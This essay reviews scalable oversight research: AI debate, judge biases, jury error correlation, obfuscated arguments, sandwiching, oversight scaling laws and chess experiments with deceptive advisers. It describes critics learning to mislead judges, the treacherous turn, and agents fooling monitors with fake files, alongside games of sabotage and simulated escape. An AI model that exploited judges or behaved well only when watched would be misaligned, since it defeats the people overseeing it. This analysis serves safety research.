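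Easy problems could plausibly encourage a critic to mislead the judge, because the critic gains only what the solver loses. If Alice, the solver, is right on 95% of problems, Bob, the critic, can win honestly on only one problem in 20. On the other 19, he can increase his reward only by persuading the judge to reject a correct answer. In Kenton's experiment, Alice started out wrong about a third of the time, so Bob had many more real errors to find. If this explanation is right, it poses a problem for overseeing very capable models, which will seldom make real errors for a critic to point out.

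But the experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so we can't be sure difficulty was responsible. Kenton's result also depended on the word limit, which stopped Bob from winning just by writing more. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. They now think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players, so on this point the two experiments agree more than their main results suggest.

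Explaining why a proof fails may take more than 150 words, so a word limit would force a critic with a good but complicated objection to leave some of it out. The limit also removes only one trick, since a critic could presumably still learn to use jargon in 150 words.

Some of Kenton's other results are more encouraging. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism made up for this. Training made the model more accurate even when its instructions pushed it towards misbehaving, and debate improved accuracy more than training without a critic did. Training a critic with the answer key was less successful, as the critic learned to persuade the judge only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent and stubborn.

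The judges in both experiments were models. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also warns that models judging mathematics without special training are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning. People might fall for different tricks than models do. Training debaters with human judges would take a huge number of verdicts, so a developer would probably use a model of human judges instead, which would have its own errors.

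### Helping the judge

A developer could start by giving judges a better procedure. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists and scoring sheets like those used in courts and debating competitions. A judge might have to rate each side's evidence, logic and replies to objections before choosing a winner. They didn't test this, but their participants' written explanations give some reason to think it might help. Participants who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. However, the more accurate group may have been more careful readers to begin with, or have happened to get stories where the physical evidence was clear.

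Using better judges should help too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured biases in eight AI models that compared pairs of answers. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the smallest model changed its verdict 32% of the time. The stronger MiniMax models were less biased but still changed theirs 12–15% of the time. Adding meaningless text to an answer swayed the smallest model 55% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13%. A stronger judge doesn't guarantee that debate will be useful, though, since Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's ability by itself didn't predict whether a critic would help.

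Another approach is to measure the judges' biases and correct for them. Liu's team modelled the probability P that a judge picks the first speaker as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + βX

where α is the judges' usual preference between the two sides, and X is +1 if the first speaker uses a trick, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. If judges are otherwise evenly divided, a shift of 8.6 points makes β about 0.35. Reward models use the same kind of score, so a developer could subtract 0.35 from the score of a speech that uses the trick. Two equally good speeches would then earn equal rewards, with or without the jargon.

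To correct for a judge's bias, somebody has to recognise the trick in each speech and know how strongly it affects the judge. Based on Liu's figures, the right correction could be anything from about 0.1 to 0.6. Too small a correction leaves some reward for jargon, and too large a one punishes a debater who needs a technical term to explain why the other side is wrong. Training would also push debaters to exploit whatever biases the model had left out. Asking judges to rate each claim separately, along with their confidence, would give researchers more detail about which kinds of claims fool people, but researchers would still need to know which claims are true.

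### Adding more judges

Carro's vote of three judges, described in the last section, was somewhat more accurate than individual judges. But adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. If each has a separate 70% chance of being right on every question, the majority will usually be right, and a large enough group will almost never be wrong. If instead they are all right about the same 70% of questions and wrong about the rest, a thousand judges are no more accurate than one.

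Most juries fall somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues describe where with a number called the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if jurors' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. In their model, each question has its own probability q that a juror will get it right. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, with the parameters

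ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

and p is a juror's average accuracy. When ρ is close to 1, nearly every question is one that almost all jurors get right or almost all get wrong. For jurors who are right 70% of the time, the model gives these results:

| Error correlation | Accuracy with three jurors | Accuracy with a very large jury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 77% |
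| 0.7 | 70% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 70% |

Yang and colleagues then measured the correlation by asking the same model for several verdicts on each question. On one set of questions it was between 0.944 and 0.972 for models in the Qwen3 family, and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Their predictions of the juries' accuracy were typically off by eight or nine points when they assumed unrelated mistakes, but by less than one when they allowed for the correlation.

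As expected, a model tends to agree with itself. But juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if the jurors' mistakes had been unrelated. All the jurors had the same instructions and had presumably learned from much of the same text.

A human jury may not have the same correlations, since people differ in what they know. But ten historians would mostly share the same gap in knowledge on the warfarin question, so the developer would do better to replace one with a pharmacist and ask the pharmacist first.

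### Letting a debater strike out human answers

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a more ambitious fix in 2025. He asked whether a debate could reach the right result despite people's errors, rather than trying to remove those errors. In the theory of debate, a long argument breaks down into small questions that a person answers. Irving assumes that people get at most a small fraction, ε, of these questions wrong, but that nobody knows which ones.

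Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may also choose a kind of question on which he says people can't be trusted, and replace their answers to those questions with whatever he likes. The only restriction is that this kind may make up at most ε of all questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make.

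Suppose Alice claims that someone who takes paracetamol every day with warfarin needs extra blood tests. If her whole case depends on how the historian reads one guideline, Bob can strike out that answer and win. If she also has a clinical trial and a separate set of patient records, and the historian can check each without relying on the others, Bob may not have enough strikes to defeat her. If Alice relied on a common misconception instead, Bob could strike that out too. But some true claims have only one good argument, and Alice would lose those debates.

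Bob's choice has to cover too many possible questions for him to write it out as a list. Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking that copy, starting afresh each time, whether to strike out a given answer. The developer can then test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers.

The human error rate, ε, depends on which questions are sampled. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally answer, but trained debaters could learn to steer the argument towards that 1%. If half of the questions in a debate came from it, people would be wrong on at least half of what they were asked. Irving pointed this out himself. Measuring ε on the questions that debaters actually ask would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to know how often people get those questions right.

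Critics of the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε, the allowance for human error, when the correct answers aren't known. Irving replied that in some areas a larger team with more time and expertise can produce better answers to compare with. Where that isn't possible, he would raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this isn't a great solution, because it bases ε on what the system can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong.

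Another objection is that the questions that matter most may be a tiny fraction of all questions. Questions about black holes make up far less than 1% of what people are normally asked, so a 1% allowance would let Bob strike out every human answer about them. Alice could then never win a debate that depended on such an answer. A smaller allowance might avoid this, but it would protect less against human error elsewhere.

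A related worry is that human judgement may be like Newton's physics, which works very well for everyday objects but fails near the speed of light. People who knew only Newton's theory couldn't have said where it would stop working. Irving proposed looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from the kinds of questions people usually get right. He accepted that such a protocol might do this so often that developers would find it uncompetitive. All of this is still theory, and much of it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

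### Arguments too long to check

A debater can also defeat a judge who has no biases. In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob wins because he always knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. A real AI system might be confident that her total is wrong without knowing where the error is.

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. Bob doubts the conclusion but can't find the false step, so he picks ten steps for the judge to check. There is a 90% chance that all ten are sound, in which case Alice looks honest. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Alice may not know where the mistake is either, so questioning her may not expose it. The judge can't simply reject every long argument, because a correct one may be just as long, and Bob would be unable to find a false step in that one too.

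Experiments haven't settled how serious this is. Irving thinks the scalable oversight studies done since the problem was first described have been too weak to detect it. He hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and more sets of questions designed to expose the problem. Most experiments so far have used short stories, which are a poor test because an honest debater can usually find the passage that contradicts a false claim.

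Researchers are also designing protocols that might prevent obfuscated arguments. Irving lists several requirements for one such approach, including that the first debater knows how to answer the claims correctly. This condition is sensible, but it means that while the protocol might help when a model understands a result about black holes and the judge doesn't, it wouldn't help when the model has found a plausible argument and can't tell whether it is sound.

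### How much these repairs have to achieve

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would need in order to rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, debate gives the model the right goal to train towards if three conditions hold: training explores enough strategies to find the best ones, the problem of obfuscated arguments is solved, and the human input is good. The safety case therefore assumes that human judges are reliable rather than relying on debate to make them so.

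Researchers disagree sharply about whether people can meet conditions like these in time. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a public debate in August between Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers' plans for controlling superhuman systems. Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of such systems to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed. They were discussing alignment as a whole, which would require more than good human judges.

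## Can experiments with today's overseers tell us about superhuman models?

Nobody can yet test oversight on the kind of system that Irving and Yudkowsky were arguing about. If a model knows more than everyone alive, no one can check whether its overseers' judgments are correct. Researchers therefore build smaller versions of the problem, in which the overseer knows less than the model but someone else knows the answer. Most of the evidence on scalable oversight comes from these experiments, which differ a lot in which part of the problem they reproduce.

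### People in place of AI systems

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell proposed debate experiments that used people in place of language models, which couldn't yet hold a serious debate. Two experts in a subject would debate a question, one of them lying, and a layperson would judge. Irving and Askell were most unsure whether people are good enough judges, and that can be studied without any AI. Michael later did much the same thing in an experiment with a university debating team.

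Good test questions for debate experiments are hard to find. The experimenters have to know the right answer, but the wrong one has to look plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts. Neither debater should be able to prove the whole case within the word limit, because that would settle the question without a debate.

Irving and Askell's informal trials show how experiments can mislead when people stand in for AI debaters. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge, who saw only one pixel from each debater. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the test by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast. A model might not, in which case honesty would be winning for a reason that applies only to humans.

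In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the layperson who watched the debate believed the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges picked the honest side. There was only one debate of each kind, among colleagues, so the comparison is useful for designing experiments but shows little else.

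These experiments need to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest. If the debaters are inexperienced liars, the honest side may win most debates only until someone practises. Experimenters would therefore have to train the debaters and keep the ones who win before testing the judges. Few have done this with human judges. Even then, as Irving and Askell admit, there might be a better way of lying that nobody has found. People can realistically play the judge, but not a debater who is more persuasive than any human.

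### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, the design that Bowman's team used, places a model between people who know less than it does and experts who know more. Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) gives translation as an example. People who are fluent in English but barely know French try to train a model to translate between the two, and researchers compare their results with those of people fluent in both. For the warfarin question, the historian would supervise the model and a pharmacist would mark the result.

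*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual measure, the gap between the model's performance under non-expert supervision and under expert supervision. In the paper, the non-expert wants a piece of software but can't fully specify it or check the result. The model writes a requirements document, and an expert who took no part in writing it evaluates it.

Sandwiching has a big advantage over games because it reproduces a real difference in knowledge on a real task. It works only while some experts are more capable than the model, and it fails if their knowledge leaks into the method. In a comment under the post, Cotra agreed that no data from the experts should enter the training process.

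Cotra also argued that the results might carry over to superhuman models. If a way of helping non-experts works in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability, without any help from the experts, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

This argument is fairly persuasive for a small step beyond human ability, because nothing special happens to a model when it overtakes the best pharmacist. But the developer then loses the only means of noticing that the method has failed. The argument is also weaker for a model that is far more capable than any person.

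A model that behaves well only while people can catch it would be a worse problem. It would pass every sandwiching test, because the experts in those tests can catch it. Cotra discusses this possibility, known as the treacherous turn, and concedes that the proposed projects weren't designed to uncover it. The hope was that milder forms would show up first, in models too weak to do great harm.

### Hidden texts, short deadlines and weak judges

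Experts are expensive, and a commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that researchers can get non-experts more cheaply by taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or only some of the facts. The debate experiments with hidden stories do this, and they reproduce the position of a judge who depends on the model for evidence.

However, a judge who can't see a short story would understand it after an hour with the book, and one good quotation can settle the question. An overseer who has the full derivation of a result about black holes may still be unable to follow it, and more time won't necessarily help. Experiments with hidden texts test whether people can get information out of a model, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people can judge reasoning that is beyond them.

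The other shortcut is to have a weak AI model stand in for the human judge. A model is cheap, it can give thousands of verdicts, and researchers can train a debater against it, which they can hardly do with people. They can also make the gap in ability as wide as they like by choosing a weaker judge or a stronger debater. But an effect measured with a model judge may not even have the same direction with people. In Carro's study, debate made human judges more accurate and one of the model judges much less accurate.

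### Measuring the gap

Most experiments measure oversight at a single capability gap, between one kind of overseer and one model. For superhuman models, we need to know what happens as that gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with four games in which an AI model tries to defeat an AI overseer. One game was debate, and the others involved hidden identities, sabotaged code and a simulated escape.

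They gave each model two Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. One rating measures how well the model oversees, and the other how well it defeats oversight. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

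Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. In debate, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Presumably a more capable debater is better at defending both the right answer and the wrong one, so the improvements cancel out. The result was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a third the judges' ratings were mostly flat too.

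The estimate people tend to quote from this work is a predicted success rate, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, of 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. The rate for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right in 50% of debates. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate doesn't show that it works better.

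These figures already allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. According to the theory, extra steps tend to help if overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do. If the opponent would win at equal ability, a single step seems to be best.

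There are good reasons not to extend these lines very far. In Engels and colleagues' theory, skill levels off at some point, as it did in a simple counting game once models had found the perfect strategy, but they assumed no levelling off when they made their predictions about oversight. Suppose a judge and a debater are evenly matched when both have a general rating of 1,000, and the judge gains one point of skill for each further point of general rating while the debater gains none. The judge wins 91% of debates when both are rated 1,400 and 99% when both are rated 1,800. If the judge's skill stops improving at 1,400, the judge still loses one debate in eleven at 1,800. We can't tell from data that end at 1,400 which of these will happen.

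The deceptive players were also following instructions to deceive, which may be quite different from having learned to deceive in training. The researchers simulated each step of oversight separately, so they couldn't see how an error in one step affects the next. A general rating based on users' votes partly measures how well a model pleases users.

The biggest limitation for human oversight is that the rising line runs through a series of models. Each new model can be a better judge than the last, but people don't improve with every release, so a human judge is a single point on the graph. Irving and Askell made the same point as a reason for studying people early: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." If the debaters' line is flat, that may be fine, because success would then depend on the judge's own ability and hardly at all on the size of the gap. Somebody would have to test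 this with people before relying on it.

The gap seems to matter more when there is no opponent to help the judge. For each size of AI agent, *FormalJudge* (2026) tested model judges on 200 deceptive and 200 honest records of the agents' work. Every model judge became less accurate as the agents grew larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. *FormalJudge* also tested a system in which a model only picks out simple facts and a program combines them by fixed logical rules. Its lead over the best ordinary judge grew with agent size. Like a proof checker, though, this system helps only where somebody can write suitable rules.

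### Advice from better chess players

Chess programs have been better than every human for years. Chess is unusual because an experiment can include a superhuman adviser and still have an answer key, since a strong engine can identify the best move. For almost the same reason, Cotra set aside the Go program AlphaGo Zero as a case study. Winning is such a clear signal that developers don't need human judgement to train the program. This matters less in a test of overseers, because the experimenter can keep the engine's evaluation from the player.

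In 2023, a few users of the forum LessWrong tried something like this with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a fairly weak player faced a computer with help from three better players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

That liar had planned to give good advice until the player trusted him and then betray the player, but the computer played so badly that the moment never came. Halfway through, the liar talked the player out of a move that the honest adviser favoured by inventing a worry that the player's queen might get trapped. An engine later showed that the worry was correct, so the honest adviser had been recommending a mistake and the lie saved the game. Towards the end, the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that should have led to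 an easy win, but the others found it too suspicious.

The experiment would have looked like a success for oversight if it had recorded only who won. The player thought that comparing suggested moves was much easier than finding good ones, and he deliberately avoided risky positions. Avoiding them seems sensible, but it also gave him a reason to refuse good advice that he couldn't check.

In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were considerably stronger. He repeatedly misread the notation and was short of time. He took a rook despite the honest adviser's warning, lost his queen and soon lost the game. The organiser ran only these two games.

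Richard Willis tried a written version in *AI debate* (2023). Willis wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI systems that recommended different moves, one of them deceptively, and a handful of readers chose between them. In one position, a reader questioned both systems at length but never asked the honest system about the weak point in the deceptive system's plan. The reader trusted the deceptive system with 75% confidence and picked a move that turned a winning position into a losing one.

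In the other position, a reader first agreed with the honest side, then switched because the honest side's main line of play was too long to follow. The reader estimated that they could follow about three moves. Beyond that, they could judge only by which side was more persuasive. A much stronger player also chose the deceptive side's move, although the two moves were close in quality.

We can't estimate anything from two games and a few forum comments. None of the advisers was superhuman either, so these experiments didn't use the main advantage of chess, which is that superhuman engines already exist. The experiments are more useful for showing what can go wrong. For example, an honest adviser can be mistaken, or can be right but unable to explain why to a weaker player.

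Another approach is to improve the overseer. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that human players might not know. They used example positions to teach some of these concepts to four top grandmasters, who then found AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

So a superhuman system can contain knowledge that people don't have yet but can learn. But the study had only four participants, all among the best players in the world, and it scored them on whether they chose the same move as AlphaZero. An overseer needs to notice when the machine is wrong, and someone could get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without getting better at noticing its mistakes. A useful follow-up would mix in some bad moves labeled as AlphaZero's and test whether the training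 helped the grandmasters reject them.

There may also be limits to what people can learn this way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different model that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers responsible for its best play. This suggests that much of what the deeper layers contain isn't a human idea in another form, though it doesn't prove that people couldn't learn it.

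### What the shortcuts do to the results

Many studies use crowd workers who have a few minutes for each item. That is realistic for some rating work, but it is a poor model of deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, which might involve weeks of work and a team of colleagues. Jain's fact-checkers improved so much with practice that quotations no longer made a significant difference to them, so experiments with newcomers may underestimate what people can do and overestimate how much interfaces help.

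In other ways the experiments are too easy. Participants usually get one question at a time, with a clear start and end. People overseeing automated AI research would instead face large amounts of code and experimental results. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there appears to be no published work on how they could keep up.

A deeper problem is that, outside games and formal proofs, the answer keys exist because experts can still decide the questions, so the experiments leave out the questions that nobody can decide. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution. When a question spans several fields, there may be no specialist who knows the right answer, but a cardiologist might be able to rule out one of the options.

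Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, with each wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. If a model picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time, it is wrong about 3 × 5% = 15% of the time. You can estimate its accuracy this way without anybody knowing the right answers. But the estimate will be too high if the model's mistakes tend to be options that no specialist can rule out. Training a model on the specialists' verdicts would push it towards that kind of mistake.

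Researchers also need wrong answers to study, so they either pick tasks that models do badly on, as Shi and colleagues did with their 70% limit, or arrange for a quarter or half of the answers to be wrong. Participants therefore see errors far more often than the overseer of a very good model would. The errors are also the kind a model makes when a task is too hard for it, and some are fairly easy to spot, whereas a superhuman model's errors might look completely different.

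Irving and Askell worried mostly about experiments that wrongly make a method look successful. They thought failures might be easier to believe, assuming that alignment gets harder as systems become more capable. Trusting failures more is reasonable as long as the participants had a fair chance. If people can't catch a weak model's mistakes after a serious effort, they probably won't catch a stronger model's. We learn less if they fail after three minutes in a subject they have never studied. Irving and Askell also expected comparisons to carry over better than absolute scores. For example, debate may still beat consultancy with future models even if judges are no longer right 84% of the time.

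### A more telling experiment

The most useful experiments would test the extrapolation itself. Researchers could measure how well an oversight method works at several small capability gaps between overseer and model, publish a prediction for a much larger gap, and then check it.

Chess would be a good place to start. The same group of players could take advice from pairs of engines, one honest and one deceptive, that are 200, 600 and then 1,500 rating points stronger than they are. An even stronger engine would grade the moves. If players get steadily worse at picking the honest engine as the gap grows, researchers might be able to extrapolate to larger gaps. But Irving and Askell guessed that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens those of weaker judges. If so, researchers could not use good results at small gaps to predict what happens at larger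 ones.

This would take about 200 games at each gap, rather than two, to distinguish players who pick the honest engine 60% of the time from players who are guessing. Written positions, like the ones Willis used, would be much quicker than whole games.

For questions without such a clear answer, researchers can widen the gap only by choosing less knowledgeable overseers. They could give questions like the warfarin one to historians, nursing students and newly qualified pharmacists, and have a specialist mark the results. Predictions based on the better-informed groups' results should also hold for the historians. If they don't, there is little reason to trust such predictions about a model that knows more than the specialist.

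In each case, the experiment should report separately how many wrong answers people reject and how many right ones they accept. It should also train the model against those same judges, then test the judges again on the model's new mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* suggests also separating how often a check lets a false claim through from how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a check done correctly misses 10% of false claims, and people do 20% of their checks incorrectly, always letting the claim through. Then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% of false claims get through. Training the overseers could remove most of that. But if it's the 10% that grows as the gap between the model and its overseers widens, training them won't help, and the developer needs a different check.

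Finally, the same people should judge in more than one subject. A developer who wants good judges for questions with no answer key has to choose them by their record on other questions. Irving and Askell thought that the ability to judge an argument might carry over between fields even though expertise often doesn't. If people who are good at spotting bad chess advice are no better than anyone else at spotting bad medical advice, choosing judges this way won't work.
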